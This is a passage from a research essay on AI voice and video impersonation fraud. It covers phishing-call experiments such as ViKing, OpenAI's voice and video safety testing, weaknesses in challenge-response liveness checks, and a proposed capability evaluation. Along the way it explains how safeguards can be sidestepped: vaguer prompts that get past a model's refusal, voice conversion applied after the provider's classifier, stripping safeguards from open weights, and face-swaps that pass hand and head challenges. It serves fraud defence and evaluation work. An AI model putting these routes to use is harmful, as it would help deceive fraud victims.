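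Fourteen people are too few for a reliable success rate. The experiment also changed both the voice and the phone number, so some of the effect may have come from the number. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019), an older experiment with automated scam calls, found that a faked caller ID made people significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security number, even without a familiar voice.

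### ViKing: calls without a human operator

For *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built ViKing, a system that holds the conversation itself and can try again if the other person refuses. It transcribes what the person says, generates a reply with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and reads it aloud in a ready-made ElevenLabs voice. GPT-4 Turbo refused openly deceptive instructions in an early trial but accepted less explicit ones.

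The 240 participants each played a secretary at a fictitious company and had a page of invented company information to refer to. Each took three calls without being told that the caller was an AI. Two calls were harmless. In the third, ViKing posed as a business partner who needed the chief executive's private number, a personnel officer who needed the secretary's Social Security number, or an IT specialist who needed the password.

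The experiment had four groups of 60 participants, and each group received a stronger warning than the last. The table shows how many gave away the information.

| Warning beforehand | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of such information | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
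| A video about phone attacks on the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Overall, 124 participants (52%) gave the information away. When Figueiredo and colleagues later revealed that the callers were AI, 197 participants (82%) said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Only 43 suspected it later or never, so at least 81 of the 124 who gave the information away said they had suspected an AI early on.

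Some of that suspicion may be hindsight, and the question covered all three calls. Still, sounding human seems to have made only a modest difference. The correlation between how realistic participants found the voice and whether they gave the information away was 0.195, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Failed calls lasted longer on average than successful ones, so staying on the line was not a sign of success. Successful calls averaged 92 seconds and all malicious calls averaged 109, so the failed ones must have averaged about 127. Perhaps ViKing tried again after people refused, or longer calls gave people more time to notice something wrong.

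Many participants protected the company without having to decide whether the caller was human. Of the 116 who revealed nothing useful, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email, and ViKing hung up. Another 61 refused outright. A habit of checking through another channel works equally well whether the caller is human or a perfect imitation.

ViKing's technology is now dated. In a quarter of calls, its average delay before replying was more than 2.1 seconds, whereas PersonaPlex can start replying in about a fifth of a second. Participants complained about the delays and interruptions, so a newer system would probably arouse less suspicion. It is less clear whether it would also extract more information, since so many people co-operated with a caller they suspected was an AI.

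Each malicious call cost about $0.39, and the voice accounted for nearly three quarters of that. Dividing by the success rate gives a cost of $0.50 per success with unwarned participants and $1.16 with the most strongly warned group. Figueiredo and colleagues note that human scam centres are often in low-wage countries, so Heiding and colleagues' comparison with US wages probably exaggerates the advantage of AI.

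Neither estimate shows how ViKing compares with a skilled human. Figueiredo and colleagues thought it impractical to have people make hundreds of calls in coordination with the participants, so they limited their human comparison to 20 participants in one scenario, which is enough to detect only a very large difference. ViKing succeeded with eight of 20 participants in the same scenario, so its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

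### Real stakes and consent

ViKing's 52% can't be read as the share of real employees who would be fooled. Participants lost nothing by giving away the password, which was invented, and they were encouraged to co-operate by the instruction to act as a helpful secretary. But participants given the strongest warning had heard shortly before the calls that criminals had been targeting the company, and few employees answer the phone with such a recent reminder.

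The experiment by Tu and colleagues was much closer to real life, because they called 3,000 university staff who did not know they were in a study. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that 3.7% of them may have entered digits of their Social Security number, and that 10.33% may have done so among those who received the most effective version of the call.

These rates are far below ViKing's, but the studies counted different people. Tu and colleagues included everyone they called, and people had to press 1 to continue before they heard the request. Figueiredo and colleagues excluded 20 volunteers who let the calls go to an answering machine. ViKing's 52% is therefore the success rate among people who picked up and talked, while the 3.7% also reflects everyone who ignored the call or hung up. The scripts differed too, and ViKing could hold a conversation,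 so the gap doesn't measure the effect of real stakes alone.

Ethics rules explain much of this difference in design. Figueiredo and colleagues considered it indefensible to extract real secrets from participants, so they used invented ones. They recruited through a platform where people can agree in advance to studies that involve deception, and explained the purpose afterwards. They knew that paid volunteers might behave differently from people who answer an unexpected call.

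Researchers can sometimes ask for consent after the call. For *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues cold-called 36 blind and 36 sighted people with fake offers of lower interest rates or requests about Social Security numbers. Some heard a spoken scam warning first. The researchers recorded what people did, then explained the study and asked for permission to use the results.

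Testing unsuspecting people is easier to defend when the call is a dull one about interest rates than when a daughter seems to be crying for help. Explaining the test afterwards can't undo the several minutes her parents spent believing she was in danger. The daughter must also agree to have her voice cloned, and if she warns her parents, the test is spoiled. Recruiting pairs who both agree to take part, as in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, solves the problem of permission, but the person who answers then knows to expect something. The relative-in-distress scam drew the highest stated compliance in Heiding and colleagues' survey, and it is also the one researchers would find hardest to test on unsuspecting people.

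## What AI developers test before releasing voice and video models

Before releasing a voice model, a company can learn a good deal about its dangers without trying to deceive unsuspecting people. It can remove the safeguards in its own laboratory, have the model imitate consenting people, and measure how good the imitations are. But the safety reports OpenAI has published for its voice and video models since 2024 mostly measure how reliably the safeguards work.

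### Preset voices in GPT-4o

In August 2024, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. GPT-4o takes in speech and produces it directly, replying after 0.32 seconds on average. OpenAI warned that fraud could increase if users could upload a recording of someone and have the model speak in that person's voice, so it limited the model to preset voices it had created with voice actors.

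The model still sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it without being asked. In one test recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI describes such cases as rare and links some of them to short, often inaudible messages from users in noisy places.

To keep the model from speaking in unapproved voices, OpenAI trained it on examples in the preset voices and added a separate classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and blocks the output if it doesn't match the chosen preset. The classifier's recall, the share of unapproved voices it caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test samples included other preset voices, cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people.

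A recall of 1.0 corresponds to an APCER of zero, but the published figures don't include the number of samples, so the true miss rate could be above zero. Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common unapproved voices are. If they made up half the test, a precision of 0.96 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of approved samples. At that error rate, only about one alarm in 43 would be correct in ordinary use, where perhaps one sample in 1,000 contains an unapproved voice.

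OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal because the classifier ends the conversation when the model departs from the preset voice. That is a reasonable argument for a product that runs only on OpenAI's servers. But the classifier checks only whether a voice differs from the preset one, so its score doesn't measure how closely the unintended voices matched the users' own.

An attacker could also change the voice after it leaves OpenAI's servers. A converter such as MeanVC, running on the attacker's own computer, could turn a preset voice into the target's, and OpenAI's classifier would have checked only the preset voice. Conversion would raise the average delay from 0.32 seconds to about 0.53, not counting network delay.

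### GPT-Live and its red team

By 2026 OpenAI had moved to full-duplex voice models, and its *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) scores how safely they respond to difficult prompts. Some prompts come from real conversations that users agreed to share, and others are synthetic. For illicit behaviour, the larger model scored 0.97 on both sets, while its predecessor scored 0.74 on the real prompts and 0.63 on the synthetic ones. The other categories are sexual content, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance, self-harm, hate and gore. Requests for help with a scam might count as illicit behaviour, but the card gives no separate score for fraud or impersonation.

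The comparison is also biased toward the new models, because OpenAI built the test of real prompts from cases that the older models had handled imperfectly. A new model that was no safer overall, but made its mistakes on different prompts, would have scored higher than the older ones.

OpenAI used red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, to examine risks including impersonation, scams and manipulation. Internal and external testers worked without the finished product's filters. They started with a version that had no safety training, then tested twice more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model was "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, so it concentrated on problems such as sexual content and self-harm.

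The first round came close to testing what the model could do, because neither filters nor safety training restricted it. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, and "policy-compliant" could mean either that the model couldn't copy a voice or that it could but kept to its assigned voice unless someone pushed harder. The difference would matter a great deal if anyone obtained the model and modified it.

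### Consent and watermarks in Sora 2

Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, produced finished clips with sound, which made it more useful for prepared recordings like those in the Hong Kong fraud than for a live conversation. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the product blocked videos of real people at launch, except those who had opted in through a feature called cameo. Every video carried metadata about its origin, and downloaded videos had a visible moving watermark.

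OpenAI tested the filters by running thousands of prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which complies with requests instead of refusing them. It then measured how many of the resulting videos the filters blocked. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, they blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. In liveness testing terms, that is an APCER of 1.6% and a BPCER of 2.4%.

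The other five categories were sexual content without a likeness, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. None covered impersonation or fraud, although OpenAI's rules prohibited both. OpenAI could have used the helpful-only version to measure how convincing Sora 2's imitations were, but in the published tests it used that version only to produce material for the filters.

OpenAI argues that some deception depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it. The same video of a man asking his mother for money might be a joke between them or part of a scam. OpenAI relied partly on metadata and watermarks to reduce this risk. Metadata helps someone who receives the original file, but it would be lost if a fraudster played the clip into a video call, which transmits only picture and sound. The visible watermark would remain unless the fraudster removed it.

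OpenAI later changed the consent rules but still used the same model, Sora 2. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that by March 2026 users could make videos from photos of family and friends after declaring that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but a fraudster can falsely declare consent. Tests of the original safeguards would then have been out of date, but a measurement of how well Sora 2 imitated people would still have been valid.

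The table separates what OpenAI measured for the three models from what it described without figures.

| Model | Measured | Described without figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Detection of unapproved voices; refusal of unsafe requests and of requests to identify a speaker | Red teaming on fraud and impersonation |
| Sora 2 (2025) | Filter accuracy in six categories, one of them involving a person's likeness | Consent rules, watermarks, red teaming on use of likeness |
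| GPT-Live (2026) | Safety of responses in eight categories | Red teaming on impersonation and scams |

No entry in the middle column is a success rate for impersonation. All three models come from one company, so the table doesn't show what other developers test.

### Fraud in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and rates. In 2024 it had four categories, including persuasion. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for the other three. At the time, OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

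By July 2026, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a risk category. Its three tracked categories were biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them is about fraud or impersonation, though a scam call could be part of a cyberattack.

In Heiding and colleagues' survey, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Persuasion, the category that disappeared, was therefore the one closest to telephone fraud, although it isn't the same as impersonation.

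Before OpenAI released GPT-Live, an internal group reviewed the models and decided that on their own they couldn't plausibly rate High in any of the framework's tracked categories. That decision doesn't cover fraud. A later voice model could be much better at impersonation without reaching any of the framework's thresholds, although OpenAI's usage policies and monitoring would still apply to it.

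### What speech researchers measure

Academic researchers rarely test for misuse either. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how the field evaluates text-to-speech systems and found malicious use largely outside standard practice. Researchers usually measure how natural and intelligible the speech is, how fast the system runs and how closely the voice matches the target's. To measure the match, software turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates

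SIM = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* is the embedding of the real voice and *b* is that of the copy. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons for caution in using SIM to measure impersonation. Background noise and the recording channel can change the score, and above a certain level further gains make little difference to listeners. Some papers include the original voice sample in the audio they score and others leave it out, so their results aren't comparable. These weaknesses are consistent with the odd result that Chroma's copies scored higher than real human speech.

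Listeners now rate good voice generators so close to the top of the scale that their scores are hard to tell apart. Ratings from separate studies also can't be compared, so researchers have to put two generators into the same listening test to find out which sounds better.

Yang and colleagues want evaluations to take security into account, but they mainly recommend another safeguard test, which checks whether people can detect and trace synthetic speech afterwards, for instance through watermarks.

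Some developers of full-duplex models discuss impersonation. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) warn that scammers could exploit models like the one they released publicly. To reduce the risk, they trained and tested their model on only 52 voices. They also trained it entirely on synthetic speech and argue that it still sounds artificial enough that people are less likely to mistake it for a real person.

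Züfle and colleagues measured how closely the model followed a requested voice. The similarity score (SIM) was 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the conversations in the test data and 0.35 when they deliberately compared the wrong speakers. But every voice came from the pool of 52, so the result doesn't show whether the model could copy anyone else. They also released the training code, and training takes about two days on four graphics cards. Someone with recordings of more people could probably remove the restriction to those 52 voices at modest cost.

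An artificial sound is weak protection as well, since most of the people who gave ViKing information said they had suspected an AI.

Other research makes live speech models cheaper to run or quicker to respond, which could help an impersonator even if nobody intends it. *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) speeds up a descendant of PersonaPlex that takes its voice from a sample. The more cautious of two versions cut the language model's computing time by 38%, and listeners rated its speech and conversation almost the same as before. Kim acknowledges that such models could produce misleading speech, but says the work doesn't aim to develop or evaluate impersonation. The saving would also apply to automated scam calls, whose estimated profits were only a few dollars an hour.

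*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to choose better moments to speak and to stop. On a benchmark with hesitant speakers, its delay before replying was 0.24 seconds, compared with 1.41 for PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex's developers measured 0.17 seconds on a different test, so these delays depend heavily on the benchmark. The new model also yielded every time the user resumed speaking, while PersonaPlex did so 67% of the time. ViKing's participants had complained about delays and interruptions, so benchmarks like this one already measure part of what a live impersonator needs.

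### Testing with the safeguards removed

A safeguard test measures whether a product refuses or blocks a harmful request. A capability test measures how well the model could impersonate someone if nothing stopped it. For a single attempt, the two results combine as follows:

P(impersonation succeeds) = P(fake gets past the safeguards) × P(fake deceives the victim, if it gets past).

Suppose the safeguards miss 1.6% of attempts, as Sora 2's filters did for sexual content using a person's likeness, and 30% of the fakes that get through deceive their victims. Each attempt then has about a 0.5% chance of success. If a new model's fakes deceived 60% of victims, the chance would still be only about 1%, and the results of a safeguard test wouldn't change. Without safeguards, the same improvement would raise the chance from 30% to 60%.

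If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, attackers can often remove the safeguards. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out a separate voice classifier, and may be able to retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't see the conversations or close the user's account. A high refusal score for such a model applies only to the released version, not to modified copies.

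Developers can still make misuse harder by leaving an ability out of a model, as Züfle and colleagues tried to do, rather than training the model not to use it. But someone has to check that the ability is missing. A capability test could do that by measuring how well the model copies unfamiliar voices, before and after some retraining.

Companies that keep a model on their own servers have better reasons to rely on safeguards. OpenAI can check GPT-Live conversations as they happen, interrupt a reply, end the conversation, and act against users who break its rules. It first released Sora 2 by limited invitation so it could adjust the safeguards as it learned how people used the model. Real use may reveal scams that nobody had tested for in the laboratory. A company can also withdraw a hosted model completely. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and scheduled outside developers' access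 to end in September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

However, monitoring works only if the company can recognise fraud, and the context that would reveal it may lie outside the conversation. Victims may not report it either, since the FBI believes many don't realise AI was involved.

Safeguards on one product also don't cover a system that combines several products. ViKing combined an OpenAI language model with a voice from ElevenLabs, and developers can now build on much stronger components. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", for developers to use in their own products. An attacker could take a good conversational model that won't copy voices and pair it with a converter that only copies voices. Testing the two separately would understate what they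 can do together.

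## Where challenge-response stops working

A challenge gives evidence only if fakes fail it more often than genuine callers do. Suppose each challenge exposes a fake half the time and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users, and a caller must pass five in a row. If the results are independent,

missed fakes = (1 − 0.5)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

rejected genuine users = 1 − (1 − 0.03)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 14%.

Yasur and colleagues suggest sending several challenges when a call needs higher security, and the first line shows why. But if attackers then improve their software until each challenge exposes only 10% of fakes, the five challenges would miss 59% of fakes (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and still reject 14% of genuine users. Getting back to a 3% miss rate would take 33 challenges, which would reject 63% of genuine users.

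A pass also becomes much weaker evidence that the caller is genuine. Before the improvement, a genuine caller was about 27 times as likely as a fake to pass all five challenges (86% against 3%). Afterwards, a genuine caller was only about one and a half times as likely (86% against 59%).

### When one improvement defeats several challenges

The calculation assumes that the challenges fail independently, which is unlikely. Covering the mouth, covering an eye and holding fingers in front of the nose all test whether the software can keep an object in front of the new face. Suppose half of all attackers use software with an occlusion mask that handles every such request, and the other half use software that always fails. Each challenge then exposes half of the fakes, but all five together expose only that same half, so the miss rate is 50% rather than the calculated 3%.

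Genuine users' failures can be linked too. Someone who can't raise an arm will fail every hand challenge. If the same 3% of users failed every challenge, five challenges would reject only that 3%, but those people would never get through.

Mixing different kinds of challenge helps, but one design change can improve a fake in several ways at once. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang et al., 2026) describes a face-swap program called StreamingSwap. Some earlier programs cut out the performer's face and redrew it, which lost fine detail. StreamingSwap uses the performer's whole picture as a guide and changes only the identity, so expression, head position, gaze and lighting carry over. That should help a fake pass challenges that use head turns, facial expressions and flashes of light, which a defender might have counted as three separate tests.

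### Randomness and live performers

Draft ISO/IEC 25456 describes random challenges as a defense against videos prepared in advance. These are the most convincing fakes because the attacker can take as long as necessary to remove their flaws. If the system can ask for a left turn and a right turn in either order, the attacker needs only two videos. The draft suggests more than a hundred possible orders, and five different gestures give 120. It also requires the server to choose the order and keep it confidential, since an attacker who controls the phone or laptop might otherwise read the challenge early.

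A live performer follows each request as it comes, so going from a hundred possible orders to a million makes no difference to them.

Randomness therefore helps against face swaps only to the extent that live fakes are worse than prepared ones. According to the draft, live attacks usually have many detectable defects, but this may not stay true. Luo and colleagues report that StreamingSwap processes 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and remains stable for up to ten minutes. The model they started from ran at about 1.3 frames a second in their tests. Twenty is still below the 30 that many webcams record, and processing frames in short groups adds some delay.

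Reality Defender tested Google's selfie video with commercially available software, and both attempts succeeded. Two successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, so they don't show how reliable the attack is.

On a voice call, an attacker can also switch off the voice converter to perform part of a task. According to Yasur and colleagues, this is possible for 13 of D-CAPTCHA's 28 tasks, including whistling and knocking. For another six, the attacker can add the sound separately. The remaining nine, including humming, laughing and yawning, have to sound like the target.

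### When a challenge becomes well known

In 2026 a video made one challenge famous. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?*, a scammer on a video call was asked to hold three fingers in front of their face, and the deepfake software failed. Huntress' *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test* cites Ben Colman, the head of Reality Defender, as saying that the test was once reliable but that current models, especially real-time ones, no longer have this weakness. Colman's company sells an alternative, but both accounts could be right, since the scammer may have been using old software. If so, the test still catches some fraudsters, but passing it doesn't rule out a newer deepfake program.

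Developers also have legitimate reasons to remove such weaknesses. StreamingSwap is meant for uses such as film and live streaming, where people also want a face to look right when a hand passes in front of it. Any popular challenge that depends on a visible flaw is likely to become easier for impersonators to pass as developers fix the flaw for ordinary customers.

Yasur and colleagues expected model size to limit attackers, as would the shortage of recordings of a target humming or yawning, because a model that could handle any task might be too large to run live. They compared a voice converter of about 53 million parameters with image generators of several billion. But they warned that there was "no guarantee" that future systems would have the same limits.

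The argument about size is now weaker for video. StreamingSwap is derived from a large general-purpose video model, and Luo and colleagues made it fast enough by processing only the area around the face over a short stretch of time. The shortage of recordings may be a more lasting obstacle, at least when the target is a private individual.

Hiding how the software judges responses may not help either. Nguyen-Le and colleagues designed their attack on D-CAPTCHA for an attacker who knew the list of challenges and the system's verdicts but not how its classifiers worked.

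### When the delay is too short to notice

A defender can look for the delay that the software adds instead of examining the picture. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines a random visual target with random changes in brightness and checks how the eyes respond. A live deepfake adds its rendering delay to the normal response times, and the system applies a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from normal. A 200-millisecond delay would therefore incur 100 times the penalty of a 20-millisecond delay, which makes the test very lenient with fast software.

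The Brno experiment gives an idea of how quickly the evidence could disappear. Suppose response times in genuine and fake sessions both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the fakes are later by *d* on average. Then

AUC = Φ(*d* / (*σ*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Firc and colleagues measured a typical delay of 1.0 second and an AUC of 0.732, which would make *σ* about 1.1 seconds. If faster software cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, the AUC would fall to about 0.55, barely above chance. Customers' varied computers and connections would probably lower it further.

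The ultrasound system by Hao and colleagues avoids the network problem because it compares speech and mouth movements on the caller's phone, before the phone sends the sound. But the person receiving the call has to trust that the caller hasn't tampered with the phone or the app.

### Genuine callers who fail

Defenders can't keep adding challenges or making them harder, because genuine users have to pass them too. Draft ISO/IEC 25456 recommends rejecting no more than 15% of genuine users. In the model at the start of this section, five challenges would reject 14% of them and six would reject 17%. Under the 5% threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in its 2025 trial, the defender could issue only one challenge, since two would reject 5.9%.

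The model's 3% failure rate per gesture is not especially pessimistic. The Brno system rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, which had a median of six gestures. If the failures were independent, the rate would be about 2% per gesture.

A challenge that is hard for the software may also be hard for the caller. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to hold their nose while speaking, human judges recognised the task in only 43% of the genuine recordings, and the researchers dropped it. Playing instrumental music in the background worked best for machine detection, but they left it out of the smartphone recordings because callers would have needed a second device to play the music.

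Some people will fail because of a disability. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a detector that analyses where people look during a two-person call and is right 82.5% of the time. According to the paper, it could mistake people for deepfakes if they have strabismus, where the eyes don't point in the same direction, or social differences that affect their gaze. Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for people with known speech impediments, but a call centre won't know about a first-time caller's impediment.

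An impostor can make the same excuses as a genuine caller, such as a stiff neck, a broken camera or a bad line. Mittal and colleagues argue that years of poor phone connections have taught people to tolerate distorted speech. Yasur and colleagues expect some people to ignore warning signs to avoid offending a coworker or friend.

Even a fairly strict operator could lose most of the benefit this way. Suppose every impostor offers an excuse and the operator accepts 20% of them. With five challenges that otherwise miss 3% of fakes, the total miss rate is

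0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 22%.

An operator can accommodate a disability without creating this gap by offering a different check, such as a callback, instead of waiving the check.

### The hand test in the draft standard

The "not practical" category in draft ISO/IEC 25456 shows what can go wrong when a standard relies on a particular challenge. The category is meant for close in-person supervision, but its example of a thorough check is the request remote operators make to move a hand in front of the face.

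The hand test hardly matters when a guard is in the room, because the guard can see the person's real face and would probably notice a laptop running a face swap. It matters a great deal when the operator is remote, yet the evidence for it is weak. Covering the face got the best automatic scores in GOTCHA, by Mittal and colleagues, but in the Brno experiment it made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect.

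The Brno result is exploratory, and the hand gesture also produced the clearest difference in response time, so the evidence doesn't show that the test is useless. But a single "not practical" mark removes an attack from the pass-or-fail decision, however well the attack worked, and neither study supports enough confidence in a hand gesture to base that mark on it.

Elsewhere, the draft describes the gesture more cautiously, as a way to make visible flaws more likely, and its ordinary scoring rules could reflect this. An attack that scores 12 points without supervision would score 17 against a trained remote operator, which is still Basic. A product that failed to stop the attack would fail at Level 2, whereas marking the attack "not practical" would let the product pass. ISO/IEC could fix this by limiting the "not practical" category to attacks made in the presence of a guard and removing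 the remote example. This is a first working draft, so the editors may already have done so.

### What challenges are still good for

A challenge may still be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. If an unattended avatar can't cover its eye with a hand, a scammer faced with this challenge needs a person on every call. Heiding and colleagues estimated that some automated systems make a small profit while human callers on US wages lose money. A challenge that forces scammers to hire people could therefore make some mass fraud unprofitable, but the added wages would do little to deter someone hoping to steal HK$200 million from one company.

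The Brno experiment suggests that challenges also help a passive detector, and defenders can replace challenges that no longer work. Mittal and colleagues found six of the nine D-CAPTCHA tasks ineffective against a newer converter. Suppose those six exposed no fakes and the other three each exposed half. A bank that drew five tasks at random from all nine for each call would, on average, miss 36% of fakes and reject 14% of genuine callers. If it used only the three tasks that still worked, it would miss 12.5% of fakes and reject 9% of genuine callers.

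The bank can do this only if it knows which tasks have stopped working. Firc and colleagues recommend retesting challenges as attack tools change, and the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends regular stress tests of identity checks. These tests can include only the tools the defender has, so a criminal group with a private program might defeat a challenge long before any laboratory notices.

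Even if Mittal and colleagues are right that some sound will always defeat a deepfake, the defender still has to find that sound, and ordinary callers have to be able to make it over the phone. A bank could test some new challenges and keep them in reserve, but attackers would learn about each one the first time the bank used it on them.

### Checks that don't depend on a flaw in the fake

Lyu (2026) writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". Several other checks are available, and they establish different things. The table lists them from least to most informative for someone deciding whether to make a payment.

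| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reflection or vibration | A real object is in front of the camera now | Whether it is a person, and who |
| Verified caller ID | The call comes from a particular number | Who is calling |
| Shared key | The calling device holds the secret | Who is using the device, and whether the request is genuine |
| Call back on a known number | Someone who answers that number confirms the request | Whether the right person has the phone |

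In a physical check, the system changes the scene and looks for the effect in the picture. It can flash a light, for example. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) proposes making the caller's phone vibrate and checking whether the face blurs to match. These checks work well against a fake that doesn't react to its surroundings, but a face swap may preserve both the reflected light and the blur on the performer's real face.

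Even a perfect reflection would prove only that a physical object is in front of the camera. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) considers a robot with a real person's face, a cloned voice and moving lips. The camera would film real light on a real surface, with no software altering the picture. Today's robot faces don't look human, so nobody can yet test a convincing version.

Chen and Xu ran existing detectors on video of a robot that is easy to recognize as one. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real faces, three of six deepfake detectors flagged at least 97% of the robot's frames, while two flagged fewer than 7%. One liveness detector caught every frame but also rejected 14% of video of real people processed the same way. Chen and Xu think the successful detectors were reacting to the robot's unnatural appearance, a cue that would stop working if robots became more lifelike. Robot impersonation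 is a less immediate threat than face swaps, but it shows why a reflection can't establish identity.

Caller ID can connect a call to a known number, and phone networks can now sign that number to show that it hasn't been faked. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying identity claims, points out that the signature covers the number and its assignment, not the organisation the caller claims to represent. A fraudster calling from their own registered number could pass this check while claiming to be from a bank.

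A shared key, such as the one in CallShield by Rabhi and colleagues, is stronger because the recipient knows whom they gave it to, and a better voice generator doesn't weaken it. But someone else can use the genuine device to make a fraudulent request.

Calling back checks the request itself. If an employee calls the finance chief on a number from the company's own records, the real chief can say they never asked for a transfer. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends confirming sensitive requests through a separate channel in this way, because an attacker would have to compromise both channels at once.

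That argument holds only if the recipient chooses the second channel. In the Hong Kong fraud, the scammers followed the video conference with instructions by instant message, so they controlled both channels through which the victim heard from the "CFO". A phone number given during the suspicious call, or in the email that announced it, is equally useless for verification.

The two channels can also fail together. A thief who has the chief's phone may be able to read the chief's email, send messages and answer the callback. A cryptographic key on the same phone would fail too, unless using it required a fingerprint or PIN. Phone lines are less secure than cryptographic keys, because a criminal who persuades the phone company to move the number to another SIM card will receive the call. For a large payment, a company could use both a callback and a key, or require a second person's approval.

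Xavier also suggests having the requester approve a notification on their phone or quote a one-time code. A notification is more useful if it shows the amount and recipient, so the real executive can see what they are approving. A code read aloud is weaker, because a fraudster can call the executive at the same moment, pretend to be from the bank and ask for it.

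## How to design an impersonation capability evaluation

A callback stops a perfect fake as easily as a poor one, so it can't show which of two generators is more dangerous. To compare generators, an evaluator needs defences that a better fake has some chance of beating. Liveness laboratories have plenty of these, and a capability evaluation can reverse their test by changing the generator while keeping a reference panel of detectors, procedures and people fixed. The protocol below is a proposal, built mostly from parts already tried in standards and experiments.

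### Earlier versions of the idea

Part of this has been done for recorded speech. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which some teams generated fake Mandarin speech and others built detectors. The organisers scored each generator by its "deception success rate", the share of its clips that the detectors classified as genuine. In the second round, they released a detector for the generator teams to target and gave that round more weight to encourage teams to adapt. The generators only had to convert 499 written sentences per round into speech in two given voices, and did not have to answer questions.

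NIST ran a similar contest with written summaries of articles. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested generators against detectors, excluding pairs built by the same team. They also entered two baseline generators of their own, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detectors improved over three rounds, so a generator's score depended partly on when it entered. NIST lists audio and image versions among its upcoming challenges for 2026.

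The closest published proposal is by Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. They want researchers to score whole interactions instead of clips. Their basic measure is the attack prevention rate (APR), the share of attacks in which the recipient never completes the action the attacker wanted. Some attacks fail on their own, so they compare each defence with no defence:

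effect of the defence = APR<sub>with defence</sub> − APR<sub>no defence</sub>.

Ho and colleagues also recommend testing new attacks against a fixed defence. Their aim is to find out whether the defence still works, but the same figures can measure the generator:

uplift = APR<sub>existing tools</sub> − APR<sub>new model</sub>, with the same defence both times.

If a panel stops 98% of attacks made with existing tools and 94% of those made with a new model, the uplift is 4 percentage points.

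### The claim and the unit

The evaluator should begin by writing down one claim that the results could contradict. One such claim is that laypeople with one day to prepare and one minute of the target's recorded speech get past trained call-centre agents more often with model M than with the best existing tools. A claim about experts or video calls would need a separate test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a measured effect can also be zero or negative. Either could easily happen in an impersonation evaluation, since *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that faces from more recent generators were not necessarily harder for people to detect.

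The panel always encounters a model, an operator and a channel together, and any of the three can determine the result. The evaluator should therefore treat the combination as the unit of the test. One arm of the trial should use the new model and the other existing tools, with the operators' skill and the channel kept the same in both.

The model's version and settings must not change during the trial. If attackers would add other software, such as a converter that gives a speech model the target's voice, operators in both arms should be free to add it. The evaluator should also switch off any safeguard that an attacker could remove.

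Choosing the existing tools needs as much care as setting up the new model, because a weak baseline exaggerates the uplift. The evaluator should use the strongest tools available at the time and test them alongside the new model. As in the listening tests that Yang and colleagues examined, an old result is not an adequate baseline.

### Attackers and species

Three tiers of attacker would cover most cases:

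| Tier | Operator | Preparation | Material from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layperson | 1 day | One photo and one minute of speech |
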